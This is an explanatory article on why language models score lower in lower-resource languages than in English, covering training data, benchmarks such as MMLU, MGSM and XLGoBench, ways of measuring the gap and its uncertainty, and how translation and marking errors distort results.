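# Why language models often score higher in English than in lower-resource languages, and how the difference is measured by category

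## How models are trained and tested in several languages

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, in many languages. When researchers give a model the same test in English and in another language, called the target language, the English score is often higher. The English score minus the target-language score is called the cross-lingual gap, or simply the gap, and it varies with both the target language and the subject of the questions.

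### From text to model

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model processes a very large collection of web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Mathematically, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Nobody labels the text with facts or grammar rules. The model learns Swahili verb endings or the capital of Peru only to the extent that they improve its predictions.

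The list of tokens is fixed before pre-training starts. A common method, byte-pair encoding, begins with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbours that occur together most often in a sample of text. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. Since the frequent words in a mostly English sample are English, the same sentence usually takes more tokens in Swahili or Telugu than in English.

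The second stage is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen material, such as instructions with good answers, worked solutions, and examples of requests to refuse. A model that has only been pre-trained continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. The mix of languages can differ between the stages. For example, the pre-training data may include a fair amount of Swahili while the refusal examples include almost none.

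English dominates the first stage of training mainly because it dominates the web. About one person in twenty speaks English as a first language, yet English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses and a disproportionate share of the high-quality text behind the leading models, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), a World Bank publication. English's share of a training set can be higher than its share of the web. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training tokens for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, were 78% English, 3.5% German and 0.005% Swahili, or about 15,600 English tokens for each Swahili one. Developers of current commercial models seldom publish such figures.

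### Languages with little text

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets, which are collections of examples that people have marked up for a task, such as sentences paired with their translations. The usual classification comes from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (NLP is natural language processing, the study of language software). They sorted almost 2,500 languages into six classes, using the number of Wikipedia pages to measure raw text and the number of entries in two large catalogues to measure labelled data.

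| Class | Their name for it | Text and labelled data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Virtually none of either | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Greenlandic | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Swahili, Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
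| 3 | The Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Very much text, less labelled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | Very much of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Joshi and colleagues treat classes 0 to 2 as the languages with limited or no resources. The scheme is coarse and measures only the quantity of data. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is in class 3, although a computer program wrote most of its Wikipedia. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), adds quality to the definition of a low-resource language because the available text may represent the language and its speakers badly.

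A language can have many speakers and still have little data. Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak in India and Nepal, is in class 1 alongside Greenlandic, which has well under a hundred thousand speakers. Joshi and colleagues compare two unnamed official languages. One has 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, or about one article for every 15 speakers. The other has 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles, or about one for every 3,300. Brookings' *How language gaps constrain generative AI development* says this is partly because speakers of such languages have limited access to digital services and so put less text on the web.

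Most of the people whom the difference affects therefore live in poorer countries. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, a blog post of August 2026, notes that some under-represented languages have hundreds of millions of speakers, and that models are least accurate in places where other sources of information are also hard to reach. Its *World Development Report 2026* lists support for local languages, along with skills and connectivity, among the central barriers to the AI tools that citizens use directly in public services. It is harder to say how much of the low use of AI in these countries is due to language. In May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries, but Mahler and colleagues also report that a modest mobile data package costs more than 15% of an average person's budget in poorer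 countries, an expense that could limit use whatever language people speak.

### Two benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Researchers give many models the same questions under the same conditions. The score is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Two benchmarks appear often in research on language gaps.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered its 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing examination (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Every subject has at least 100 test questions, enough for a rough score by subject. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average. Non-specialists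 recruited online scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. GPT-3, then the strongest model of its type, scored 43.9% with 175 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. UnifiedQA, which had only 11 billion parameters but was fine-tuned on other question-answering data, scored 48.9%, an early sign of how much fine-tuning can affect a score.

The original MMLU is in English, and several groups have translated it. One version, *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), covers 42 languages, including English and Swahili. Professional translators worked on 14 of the translations and volunteers worked on 11. The other 16 are machine translations.

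MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) is much smaller. Shi and colleagues took the first 250 problems from the test portion of GSM8K, an English collection of school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Paid translators, all native speakers with at least two years' experience, translated them into Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. Each translator agreed in writing not to use machine translation, and a second translator checked a random sample. Researchers nevertheless later found errors in the released versions. MGSM now has little room left to measure improvement in mathematical skill. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a score of 89.3% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from the start of that year. Researchers still use MGSM to compare languages because few other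 tests have the same problems in so many languages.

Both are translations from English. A native test starts from local material. *NILEAGI-SUB*, for instance, has 2,569 multiple-choice questions from the Swahili-language school curriculum. Such a test can rank models on Swahili, but it has no equivalent English version, so it can't be used to calculate the gap between a model's English and Swahili scores.

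### One question in English and in Swahili

One MGSM problem is about a woman called Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, uses the English version as its sample, which ends with the question "How much in dollars does she make every day at the farmers' market?" *mR3* (2025), a paper on models that grade other models' answers, includes a Swahili version that ends with "Huwa anatengeneza pesa ngapi katika dola kila siku katika soko la wakulima?" Janet sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars, and the stored answer is 18 in both languages.

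Translation can introduce differences between the two versions before any model is involved. This Swahili text drops "fresh" from the description of the eggs, which is harmless, but dropping "the rest" would change the answer. The instructions around the question also need translating. EvalScope's English template includes instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) has matching templates in several languages, and the Swahili one also includes an instruction to think in Swahili. A clumsy phrase in the template could lower the score across all 250 problems.

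The model must next understand the problem, including who eats the eggs. In English, "she" can only refer to Janet, because the ducks are plural. In Swahili, the verb for "eats" is *anakula*, whose prefix *a-* can refer to he, she or an animal, and *bata* can mean one duck or several. The grammar therefore also allows a reading in which one duck eats three eggs for breakfast. A human reader knows at once that Janet eats them, because whoever eats the eggs also bakes muffins. A model with little Swahili in its pre-training has less basis for that inference.

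The model then has to work out the answer. Janet's problem takes three operations and no specialist knowledge. Many MMLU questions depend on recall instead. One describes a patient with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged vessel explains it. The answer is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, an artery at the base of the neck. A model might recall this fact in English but not in Swahili, even when it has processed the Swahili question correctly.

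The model must then write its result in the form that the marking program expects. The MGSM prompts in *P-MMEval* (2024) require a last line that begins with "The answer is", or its equivalent in the language of the question, followed by only the integer. A model that gets the arithmetic right but ends with *kumi na nane*, Swahili for eighteen, has made only a formatting error. MMLU in its original form avoids this problem because the model doesn't write an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D and took the most probable as its answer.

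In the last step, a program usually marks each solution by comparing the model's final number with the stored answer. Shi and colleagues kept all stored answers in the digits that English uses. If the stored answer is 18, a Bengali solution that ends in ১৮, the same number in Bengali digits, is correct, but a program that doesn't convert the digits will mark it wrong. The same can happen when a German solution writes 1,200 as 1.200.

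Any of these steps can create a gap between the two scores, and the totals alone are not enough to identify which one did. Experiments can narrow down the cause by switching one part of the process into English at a time. Shi and colleagues did this with PaLM, using six worked examples in each prompt. The model got 62.4% of the English problems right. On the Swahili problems, it got 35.2% when the worked examples had it write its reasoning in Swahili and 44.4% when they had it reason in English. The score rose to 51.2% when Google Translate first turned the Swahili problems back into English. Changing only the language of reasoning therefore closed about 9 of the 27 points between English and Swahili, and the gap shrank by roughly 7 more when the model no longer had to process Swahili at all. The remaining 11 points could come from errors in translating the problems into Swahili or back into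 English, or partly from chance, as each problem is worth 0.4 points.

GPT-3's results in Telugu are more extreme. It solved 0.4% of the problems when both question and reasoning were in Telugu, and 42.8% after machine translation into English, which shows that it could do the arithmetic. The comparison somewhat favors English, however, because Telugu takes so many tokens that only one worked example fitted into GPT-3's prompt, compared with six in English.

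In a newer experiment that isolates comprehension more strictly, *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models passages from 150 professionally translated articles and varied only the language of the passage. The models always answered in English and were scored against the same English reference answer for every language, so difficulty writing the target language could not lower their scores. Scores still fell in all five models, by an average of 0.078 from 0.456 in English, on a 0-to-1 scale of word overlap with the reference answer. The loss did not simply follow the resource classes, since it was smaller for Swahili, in class 2, than for Portuguese, which was included as the example of a well-resourced language.

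## The gap as a number: differences, ratios and uncertainty

Suppose a model answers 90% of a test correctly in English and 78.3% of the same test in Yoruba. The gap is the difference, 11.7 percentage points. As a ratio, the Yoruba score is 87.0% of the English score (78.3 / 90). The gap can also be measured by comparing error rates. The model gets 10% of the questions wrong in English and 21.7% in Yoruba, so its error rate is 2.17 times as high in Yoruba.

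The 87.0% is a real result, while the 90% is an assumption. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, has scores on Global-MMLU, the translated version of MMLU, for four current Claude models in 15 languages. Every score is a percentage of the same model's English score. For five of the languages, the scores are:

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
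| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The page omits the English accuracies, so a reader can't work out the gap in points or the ratio of errors. If both models scored 90% in English, the gap in Yoruba would be 11.7 points for Haiku 5.5 and 1.35 points for Fable 5.2. If Haiku's English accuracy were 80%, keeping 87.0% of it would mean a gap of 10.4 points and 1.5 times as many errors in Yoruba as in English. At 95%, it would mean a gap of 12.4 points and 3.5 times as many errors.

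For one model on one test, all three measures put the languages in the same order, because the English score is the same in every comparison. English scores differ between models, so the measures can rank models differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, released with the model in February, lists the Global-MMLU accuracies of five models. The first two columns below are from the card, which averages 12 low-resource languages, and the other three are calculated from them.

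| Model | English | Low-resource average | Gap in points | Share of English score | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 94.7% | 1.89 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1% | 87.2% | 5.9 | 93.7% | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9% | 85.5% | 8.4 | 91.1% | 2.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9% | 83.8% | 9.1 | 90.2% | 2.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1% | 81.3% | 11.8 | 87.3% | 2.71 |

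Opus 4.6 has a smaller gap than Sonnet 4.6 and keeps more of its English score, but its error rate rises by a larger factor. Because it makes fewer mistakes in English, the same number of extra mistakes produces a larger ratio. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro also swap order between these measures, although rounding in the published scores could account for that.

When results are averaged over several models or subjects, differences and ratios can also rank languages differently. A model might score 98% in English on an easy subject and 70% on a hard one, against 94% and 68% in Swahili and 97% and 63% in Telugu. Telugu then looks worse by average difference, with a gap of 4 points against 3 for Swahili. But Swahili looks worse by average error ratio, at 2.0 against 1.4 for Telugu, because the model makes three times as many errors in Swahili as in English on the easy subject.

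The best measure depends on the use. The gap in points is the net number of correct answers lost per hundred questions. Someone who has to catch a model's mistakes may care more about the error ratio, but when English accuracy is high, small changes in the error rates can change that ratio a lot. Some MMLU questions have incorrect stored answers, which count against a model in every language. Suppose such questions made up 3 of Opus 4.6's 6.1 points of English error. Without them, its error ratio would be 3.7 instead of 2.4, while the gap would still be about 8.4 points.

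### What the totals leave out

An average over languages can hide large gaps in some of them. Sonnet 4.6's gap averaged 1.9 points in 15 high-resource languages and 2.7 points in 14 mid-resource ones, but among the low-resource languages it ranged from 3.8 points in Nepali to 16.2 in Igbo. Gemini 3 Pro's largest gap was 8.2 points, in Yoruba.

Newer Claude models lose much less of their English score in Yoruba. Sonnet 4.5 kept 78.6% of it, Sonnet 4.6 kept 86.4%, and the current Sonnet 5.5 keeps 93.6%. Some of the improvement from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 may come from the test settings. These models can write out reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic limited Sonnet 4.5 to 1,024 tokens of reasoning but let Sonnet 4.6 reason at maximum effort. With reasoning switched off, Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points lower on Global-MMLU.

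The settings also complicate comparisons between companies, because a gap describes a model at a particular setting. On a sample of 100 English questions, the median reasoning length was 1,078 tokens for Gemini 3 Pro, 246 for Sonnet 4.6 and 127 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

A gap can also be negative. MILU tests culturally specific knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8% on it in Hindi and 91.7% in English, and the other four models also scored higher in Hindi. It seems unlikely that all five are better at Hindi than English, so the Hindi questions may be easier.

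Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 adds INCLUDE, a set of questions from regional examinations in 44 languages. Anthropic averaged the MILU and INCLUDE scores over five runs but ran Global-MMLU only once. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a single run doesn't show how much the score would vary.

The current table is also uncertain because Anthropic leaves out questions that the model did not answer or that were blocked by safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous content. This removes up to 1.7% of the questions from a score. Fable 5.2's scores in the 14 other languages are all within 1.5% of its English score, so the share of questions removed could be as large as the differences from English.

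Suppose Fable 5.2's English accuracy is 90% and 1.7% of the questions are missing from both the English and the Yoruba score. The gap on the remaining questions is 1.35 points. If the model would have got every missing question right in English and wrong in Yoruba, the full gap would be 3.0 points. In the opposite case, it would be −0.4 points. The full gap is probably much closer to 1.35 points, because many of the same questions are likely to trigger the classifiers in both languages. Scoring only the questions that the model answered in both languages would at least base both scores on the same questions.

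### Pairing the questions

Even when no questions are missing, the gap depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Its standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary if researchers drew new sets of questions of the same kind. To calculate it properly, they need the model's result on each question in both languages.

Take a test of *n* questions. Let *b* be the number that the model gets right only in English and *c* the number it gets right only in the target language. Give each question a value of +1 in the first case, −1 in the second, and 0 if the model is right in both languages or wrong in both. The gap is the average of these values:

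gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

The variance of a set of values is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Here the square is 1 for each of the *b* + *c* questions on which the languages differ and 0 for the rest. The variance of an average of *n* independent values is smaller by a factor of *n*, which gives:

variance of the gap = [(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²] / *n*

The standard error of the gap is the square root of its variance. Suppose a model answers 400 questions in both languages, with 300 right in both, 40 right only in English, 16 right only in the target language and 44 wrong in both. It scores 85% in English and 79% in the target language, so the gap is 24/400, or 6.0 points. The variance is (0.14 − 0.0036)/400 = 0.000341, where 0.14 is the share of questions right in only one language and 0.0036 is the square of the gap. The standard error is therefore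 1.85 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 6.0 ± 1.96 × 1.85, or 2.4 to 9.6 points.

Calculating the interval from only the two totals, as if they came from separate sets of questions, makes it too wide, because a question that is hard in English is usually hard in the other language too. The variance would be (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.79 × 0.21)/400, which gives a standard error of 2.71 points and an interval of 0.7 to 11.3. Pairing the results removes the effect of this shared difficulty. Without pairing, researchers would need about 860 questions in each language to get the same precision as 400 paired ones.

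When developers publish only totals, readers can't calculate how precise the gap is, because different paired results can produce the same totals. Scores of 85% and 79% are also consistent with *b* = 24 and *c* = 0, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points, or with *b* = 84 and *c* = 60, which gives 3.0. Small categories make the problem worse, since the standard error grows as the number of questions falls.

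### When questions share a text

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage. If the model misinterprets a sentence, or the translator mistranslated it, several answers can be wrong for the same reason.

If each passage has *m* questions and the paired results for two questions on the same passage have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If the 400 questions came from 40 passages with ten questions each, a correlation of 0.1 would multiply the variance by 1.9 and widen the interval from 2.4 to 9.6 points to 1.0 to 11.0 points.

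Researchers can allow for this without estimating *ρ* by using a bootstrap that resamples whole texts. In their experiment, which varied only the language of the passage, da Silva and Eicher drew 150 articles at random from their set of 150, allowing repeats, and kept every question and answer attached to its article. They then recalculated the gap and repeated the process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.072 to 0.084, around an estimate of 0.078.

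The estimate is the average of 12,895 scores for answers to English passages minus the average of 202,776 scores for answers to passages in 16 other languages, without pairing individual questions. Each redraw keeps all language versions of an article together, so the interval still accounts for their shared content. Languages with more answers count for slightly more, but weighting every language equally changes the result only to 0.077.

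The articles come from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who publish in more than 1,000 languages and use human translators. This let the researchers include languages that rarely appear in benchmarks, such as Fon, from West Africa, and Aymara, from the Andes. The study covers 18 languages, including English and Portuguese. A language model wrote the questions and reference answers in English, based on the English articles. Each of the five tested models received a whole article and answered all its questions at once. The main result uses questions that require a model to make inferences, combine several paragraphs or judge the purpose of the text.

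The study's word-overlap score, Token-F1, combines precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The drop of 0.078 in F1 is 17% of the English score, but it does not mean that the models got 17% fewer questions right, because a correct answer can have an F1 below 1. For example, if the reference is "because he wanted to protect his family" and the model answers "to protect his family", precision is 1, recall is 4/7 and F1 is 0.73.

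Most of the drop is already present in Portuguese, a well-resourced language, where the gap is 0.061. The gap for the 16 other languages is on average only 0.016 larger (interval 0.013 to 0.020). Part of the Portuguese gap may come from wording. A model that reads the English article can copy the reference answer's words, while a model that reads Portuguese must translate and may choose equally good words that don't match. The results by question type fit this explanation: the gap was 0.242 for questions whose answer is a phrase in the text and 0.044 for questions about the text's purpose, where there is less to copy. da Silva and Eicher report that measures of meaning reduce the penalty for rewording but still show a loss.

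Subtracting the Portuguese gap removes this effect to the extent that it is the same in every language. The remaining gap is 0.059 for Ayacucho Quechua, 0.048 for Aymara, 0.043 for Fon and −0.016 for Swahili.

The gap also varied by model, from 0.062 for GPT-5.6 Terra to 0.101 for Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 also had the highest English score. Three runs on a subset of 40 articles gave overall gaps of 0.073, 0.079 and 0.070. Sonnet 5's own gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.111 across those runs, so one run can be a poor guide to a single model. How failed answers were scored made little difference. Counting the 1,499 missing or unreadable answers as zero gave the reported gap of 0.078, and dropping them gave 0.076.

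The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. The gap was 0.152, about twice the main figure, on questions that the articles' editors had written for human readers. It was 0.136 on a separate collection of translated texts, with three of the models and a different mix of questions.

Human ratings offer limited support. After quality checks, 177 native English speakers had judged a sample of the answers, but they agreed little more than chance would produce. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.072 for whether an answer was adequate and 0.154 for how many of the required facts it included, both far below the researchers' reliability threshold of 0.67. Direct comparisons between two answers by the same model to the same question were more informative. Raters preferred the answer from the better-resourced language in 85 of 138 clear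 choices, or 61.6%.

### Ceilings and floors

A gap can also be small because the test leaves little room for a larger one. da Silva and Eicher gave four of their models 36 questions without an article, and the models still scored 0.285 from general knowledge and guesswork. Adding the article raised the score by 0.147 in English, 0.087 in Portuguese and 0.006 in Fon. Even a model that could read no Fon would score about 0.285 on these questions, and this floor effect means the gap between English and Fon could hardly be larger.

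Random guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test, and on MMLU it earns 25%. A model that drops from 90% in English to 78.3% in another language therefore goes from 65 points above chance to 53.3. It keeps 87% of its raw score but only 82% of its advantage over guessing.

A ceiling effect can also hide a gap. If a model gets nearly every question right in both languages, the measured gap is close to zero, even if the model would do worse in one of them on harder questions. Older tests are running into this problem. On a corrected version of MGSM, for instance, one Gemini model's gap between English and Telugu was down to 1.2 points.

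*XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both limits with puzzles that can be made as easy or as hard as needed. In one, the model tracks a merchant's wealth through a jumbled list of transactions. In another, it starts in one room and must work out where a sequence of keys leads. A variant adds probabilities, and the model must name the eight most likely final rooms. The last two tasks are finding the shortest chain of friends between two people and ranking players from their match results.

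A program generates each puzzle from about five short templates on average, and native speakers checked the translations. People and places have codes such as A1234 instead of names, so unfamiliar names cannot affect the result. The answer-format instructions stay in English in every version, so the test does not measure how well a model follows such instructions in other languages.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 31B and GLM-5.1 in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Tamil and Telugu. Each puzzle had 20 difficulty levels, with 50 questions at each level in each language, for a total of 140,000 prompts.

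The models were almost always right on the easiest puzzles and almost always wrong on the hardest, whatever the language. The gaps appeared in between, because accuracy usually began to fall at a lower difficulty in the other languages than in English. On the room puzzle with about 670 rooms, Gemini 3 Flash was right 86% of the time in English and 32% in Hindi.

Jain and colleagues summarise each pair of languages with the signed maximum divergence. They first fit a smooth curve *f*(*c*) to the accuracy in each language at difficulty *c*. They then find *c*\*, the difficulty at which the two curves are furthest apart, and subtract:

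signed maximum divergence = *f*(*c*\*) in English − *f*(*c*\*) in the target language

The result, a worst-case gap, is positive if English is ahead at that point and negative if it is behind. The paper also reports each model's average accuracy over the whole range of difficulty, from which one can calculate an average gap. For Gemini 3 Flash on the room puzzle in Hindi, the worst-case gap is 53.5 points and the average gap is 23.3. The next table shows both measures averaged over all 20 combinations of model and puzzle, and the largest single worst-case gap, all in points.

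| Language | Worst-case gap, averaged | Gap over all levels, averaged | Largest worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 14.9 | 4.2 | 45.1 |
| Tamil | 14.1 | 4.0 | 43.9 |
| Hindi | 13.0 | 3.7 | 53.5 |
| Arabic | 12.5 | 3.4 | 61.2 |
| Japanese | 8.5 | 2.6 | 47.7 |
| Chinese | 5.8 | 1.4 | 28.4 |

The worst-case figures are more than three times the averages, and neither predicts the gap a user would see on an ordinary task. The average depends on the range of puzzles the researchers chose. Adding many more puzzles that no model could solve would shrink the average towards zero but leave the worst-case gap unchanged. The worst-case gap applies at only one level of difficulty, which differs between models, puzzles and languages. It is also rarely zero, since chance alone will separate two fitted curves somewhere. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's worst-case gap of 3.5 points on the merchant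 puzzle in Hindi has a standard deviation of 4.7, so it is no evidence of a real difference.

The gaps varied by model and puzzle. On the ranking puzzle, they appeared for most models and languages. On the friendship puzzle, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed no significant gap in any language, and GLM-5.1, from a Chinese company, scored up to 25.5 points higher in Chinese than in English.

Translation errors are an unlikely explanation for the gap, because the easy puzzles use the same templates and the models solved them in every language. The researchers also translated the templates with the largest gaps back into English and found no significant change in accuracy. They found no consistent link between the size of the gap and the length of the model's reasoning.

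These results affect how to read a table in which Fable 5.2 keeps at least 98.5% of its English score in every language. Jain and colleagues did not test Fable 5.2, and its gaps may well be smaller than those of the models they tested. But Global-MMLU has a fixed set of questions, and a strong model answers most of them correctly in any of these languages. A near-zero gap on Global-MMLU is therefore good evidence that the gap is small for questions of that difficulty, but much weaker evidence that it is small for harder ones.

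## Whether a translated question is still the same question

A lower score in Swahili than in English shows that a model is worse at working in Swahili only if the Swahili questions set the same task as the English ones and the marking treats correct answers in both languages alike. These two assumptions usually go unstated.

Some tasks don't exist in every language. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) translated IFEval, a set of 541 English prompts with instructions that a program can check, into five languages. Some of the prompts ask for an answer in capitals, which the Arabic and Hindi scripts don't have, so the researchers removed such prompts from every language, leaving 371. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday practical knowledge, dropped a question that depended on the difference between melting and dissolving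 sugar, because at least 25 of its language varieties use one verb for both. It also dropped two questions about compass directions from the Ekpeye version alone, since Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east or west.

Other changes are accidental. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a puzzle that lost the phrase "than the other N combined" in two translations, which left its comparison incomplete. All twelve models scored 0% on it in both languages. A uniform zero is easy to notice, but most translation errors affect only one question among hundreds and lower the total score slightly.

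### Correcting MGSM

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, checked both premises on the school word problems of MGSM. The researchers, all at Google, gave each problem once to each of 11 models and marked the answers with the program that Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, uses for this test. Every model scored at least 94.4% in English, but eight of the 11 did worse in French than in Swahili. GPT-5, for example, scored 80.0% in French and 95.2% in Swahili. Models have far more text to learn from in French than in Swahili, so a fault in the test was a more likely explanation than a weakness shared by so many models.

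Professional translators produced MGSM, but it still contained errors. In one problem, a glass costs $5 and "every second glass" costs 60% of that. The German version has "jedes weitere Glas", which means each additional glass. Four glasses would cost 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 16 dollars in English but 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14 dollars in German, so a model that interprets the German correctly is marked wrong. Another problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, while its German version asks how many are. Some errors did little harm. One German problem has Thursday where the English has Tuesday, but most models still gave the intended answer.

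The marking program lowered scores further. It looks for a fixed word such as "Answer", deletes any commas after it and takes the last number, treating a full stop as a decimal point. It therefore reads the French 2.000, meaning two thousand, as 2, and the French 18,00, meaning eighteen, as 1800. It also doesn't convert Bengali digits, which some models used. The researchers wrote a new version that takes the last number anywhere in the response, ignores two final zeros after a comma or full stop, and converts Bengali digits.

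To find bad translations without checking every question by hand, the researchers looked for questions that most of the strong models got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated these again, Gemini checked that the new translations kept the relevant facts, and the models tried the new versions. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or reworded the English original where they thought it was ambiguous. They changed 22 of the 250 English problems. One was about a quilt with a row for each year of a man's holidays since he was 23. He is now 34, so the quilt could have 11 or 12 rows.

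The researchers scored every combination of old and new questions with old and new marking, so the effects of the two corrections can be separated:

| Model and language | Original | New marking only | New questions only | Both | English, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6% | 93.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% | 100.0% |
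| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 78.8% | 81.2% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 81.2% | 81.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 97.2% |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 99.6% |

GPT-5's gap in French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, and changes to the marking and the questions contributed roughly equally. In German, its whole improvement came from changes to the questions. The Bengali score of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, doubled mainly because the new program could read the digits in its answers. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each model's best and worst languages ended up at most 2.0 points (five questions) apart, and English was not the best language for any of them.

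Correcting the translations did not close all the gaps in smaller models. GPT OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, still had a gap of 18.4 points in Swahili, down from 22.0. Gemma 3 12B had a gap of 12.0 points in Swahili, and GPT-5 Nano had one of 7.6 in Telugu. These models solved nearly all the problems in English, and stronger models solved nearly all the corrected Swahili and Telugu versions. Neither weak arithmetic nor unsolvable translations can therefore explain much of the remaining gaps.

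The near-zero gaps in the strongest models are less conclusive, because the researchers used those models' failures to choose which questions to repair. When most of the strong models fail a Telugu question, the translation may be wrong, or it may be correct but hard to understand. The procedure replaces the question in either case and stops once the models succeed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the changes by type, the largest group was improvements in clarity and precision, followed by corrections of wrong values. Some of the improvement in scores may therefore come from easier wording. A review of every question by bilingual checkers who had not seen the models' answers would be more convincing.

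This objection doesn't apply to the new marking, which alone added 10 points for GPT-5 in French and 41 for Gemma 3 27B in Bengali. The objection also makes the remaining gaps in smaller models more credible, because if the repairs made the Swahili questions easier than the originals, GPT OSS 20B's true gap would be larger than 18.4 points.

Strong models also score close to the maximum on the corrected test. Peter and colleagues accept that harder tests might still reveal a gap between languages, as XLGoBench did with puzzles built from a few checked templates.

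On harder tests, a low score in another language can have little to do with language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) manually classifies the errors that a large Qwen3 model made on a mathematics competition translated into 11 languages. Most were mistakes of logic or calculation, which the model made while reasoning in English, and few came from misunderstanding the question. Subtracting the English score removes such mistakes from the gap to the extent that the model makes them as often when the question is in English.

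### How many translations contain errors

MGSM is small enough for a team to examine closely, but many other tests are much larger and were translated by machine. EU20 consists of five English tests that researchers translated into 20 European languages with DeepL, a commercial translation service. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, it includes ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In the fifth test, HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday activity.

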